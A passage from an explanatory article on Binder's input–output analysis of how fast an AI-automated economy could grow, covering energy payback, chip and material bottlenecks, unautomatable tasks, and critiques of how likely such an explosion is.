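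Different panels could change this substantially, whereas better instructions to the people or robots who install them would not. Binder sketches a solar power system that would last one year instead of 25 and would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, even if it had to send power 1,000 kilometres. Even after accounting for lags and the factories that make the equipment, energy output could double within weeks. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so this counts as a gain from new technology rather than from better direction.

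### Chips, customers and copper

Several readers doubted that the whole economy could expand so quickly, and one suspected that chip factories would limit its growth. Advanced chips need long supply chains and highly specialised machines, so doubling chip production every year with current technology might be hard.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital in such an economy, and that the economy could make up for long construction times by starting more factories. But Binder had not examined chips in detail and acknowledged that the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Growth could also slow sharply for a time if AI needed a thousand times more computing than expected. The reply is more convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries than for the first few years, when AI developers and robot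 makers would compete for a limited number of chips.

Another objection is that nobody would buy so much; one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new kinds of goods, or on governments and companies that wanted more factories and weapons than their rivals. People could also consume much of the output along the way. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

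Most raw materials would slow growth only slightly, because mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. If the economy became ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper might take more than three times as much capital. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that more expensive metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

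Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching the economy to solar power with batteries would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed is not enough.

Some tasks might also be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of people. This assumes that nearly everyone can learn the remaining task and is willing to do it. If it were a specialised job, such as commissioning chip factories, the economy would run out of suitable workers much sooner.

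Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of American businesses' TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Growth could therefore remain well below Binder's rates for as long as a few essential tasks still needed people.

### Possible or likely?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

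This criticism is fair, because the tables show what an economy could build if its owners wanted to expand as fast as possible and nobody stopped them. They don't cover whether AI will learn to do all the work, whether governments will allow the factories, or whether owners will prefer to spend their profits. Binder accepts the first point, writing that a forecast of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

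On the other two, Binder relies mainly on competition. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other would produce more than twice as much. A government that feared its rival would have a strong reason to keep up. But it could also negotiate limits, block the sale of chips or threaten to attack the new factories, and input–output tables can't be used to predict which it would choose.
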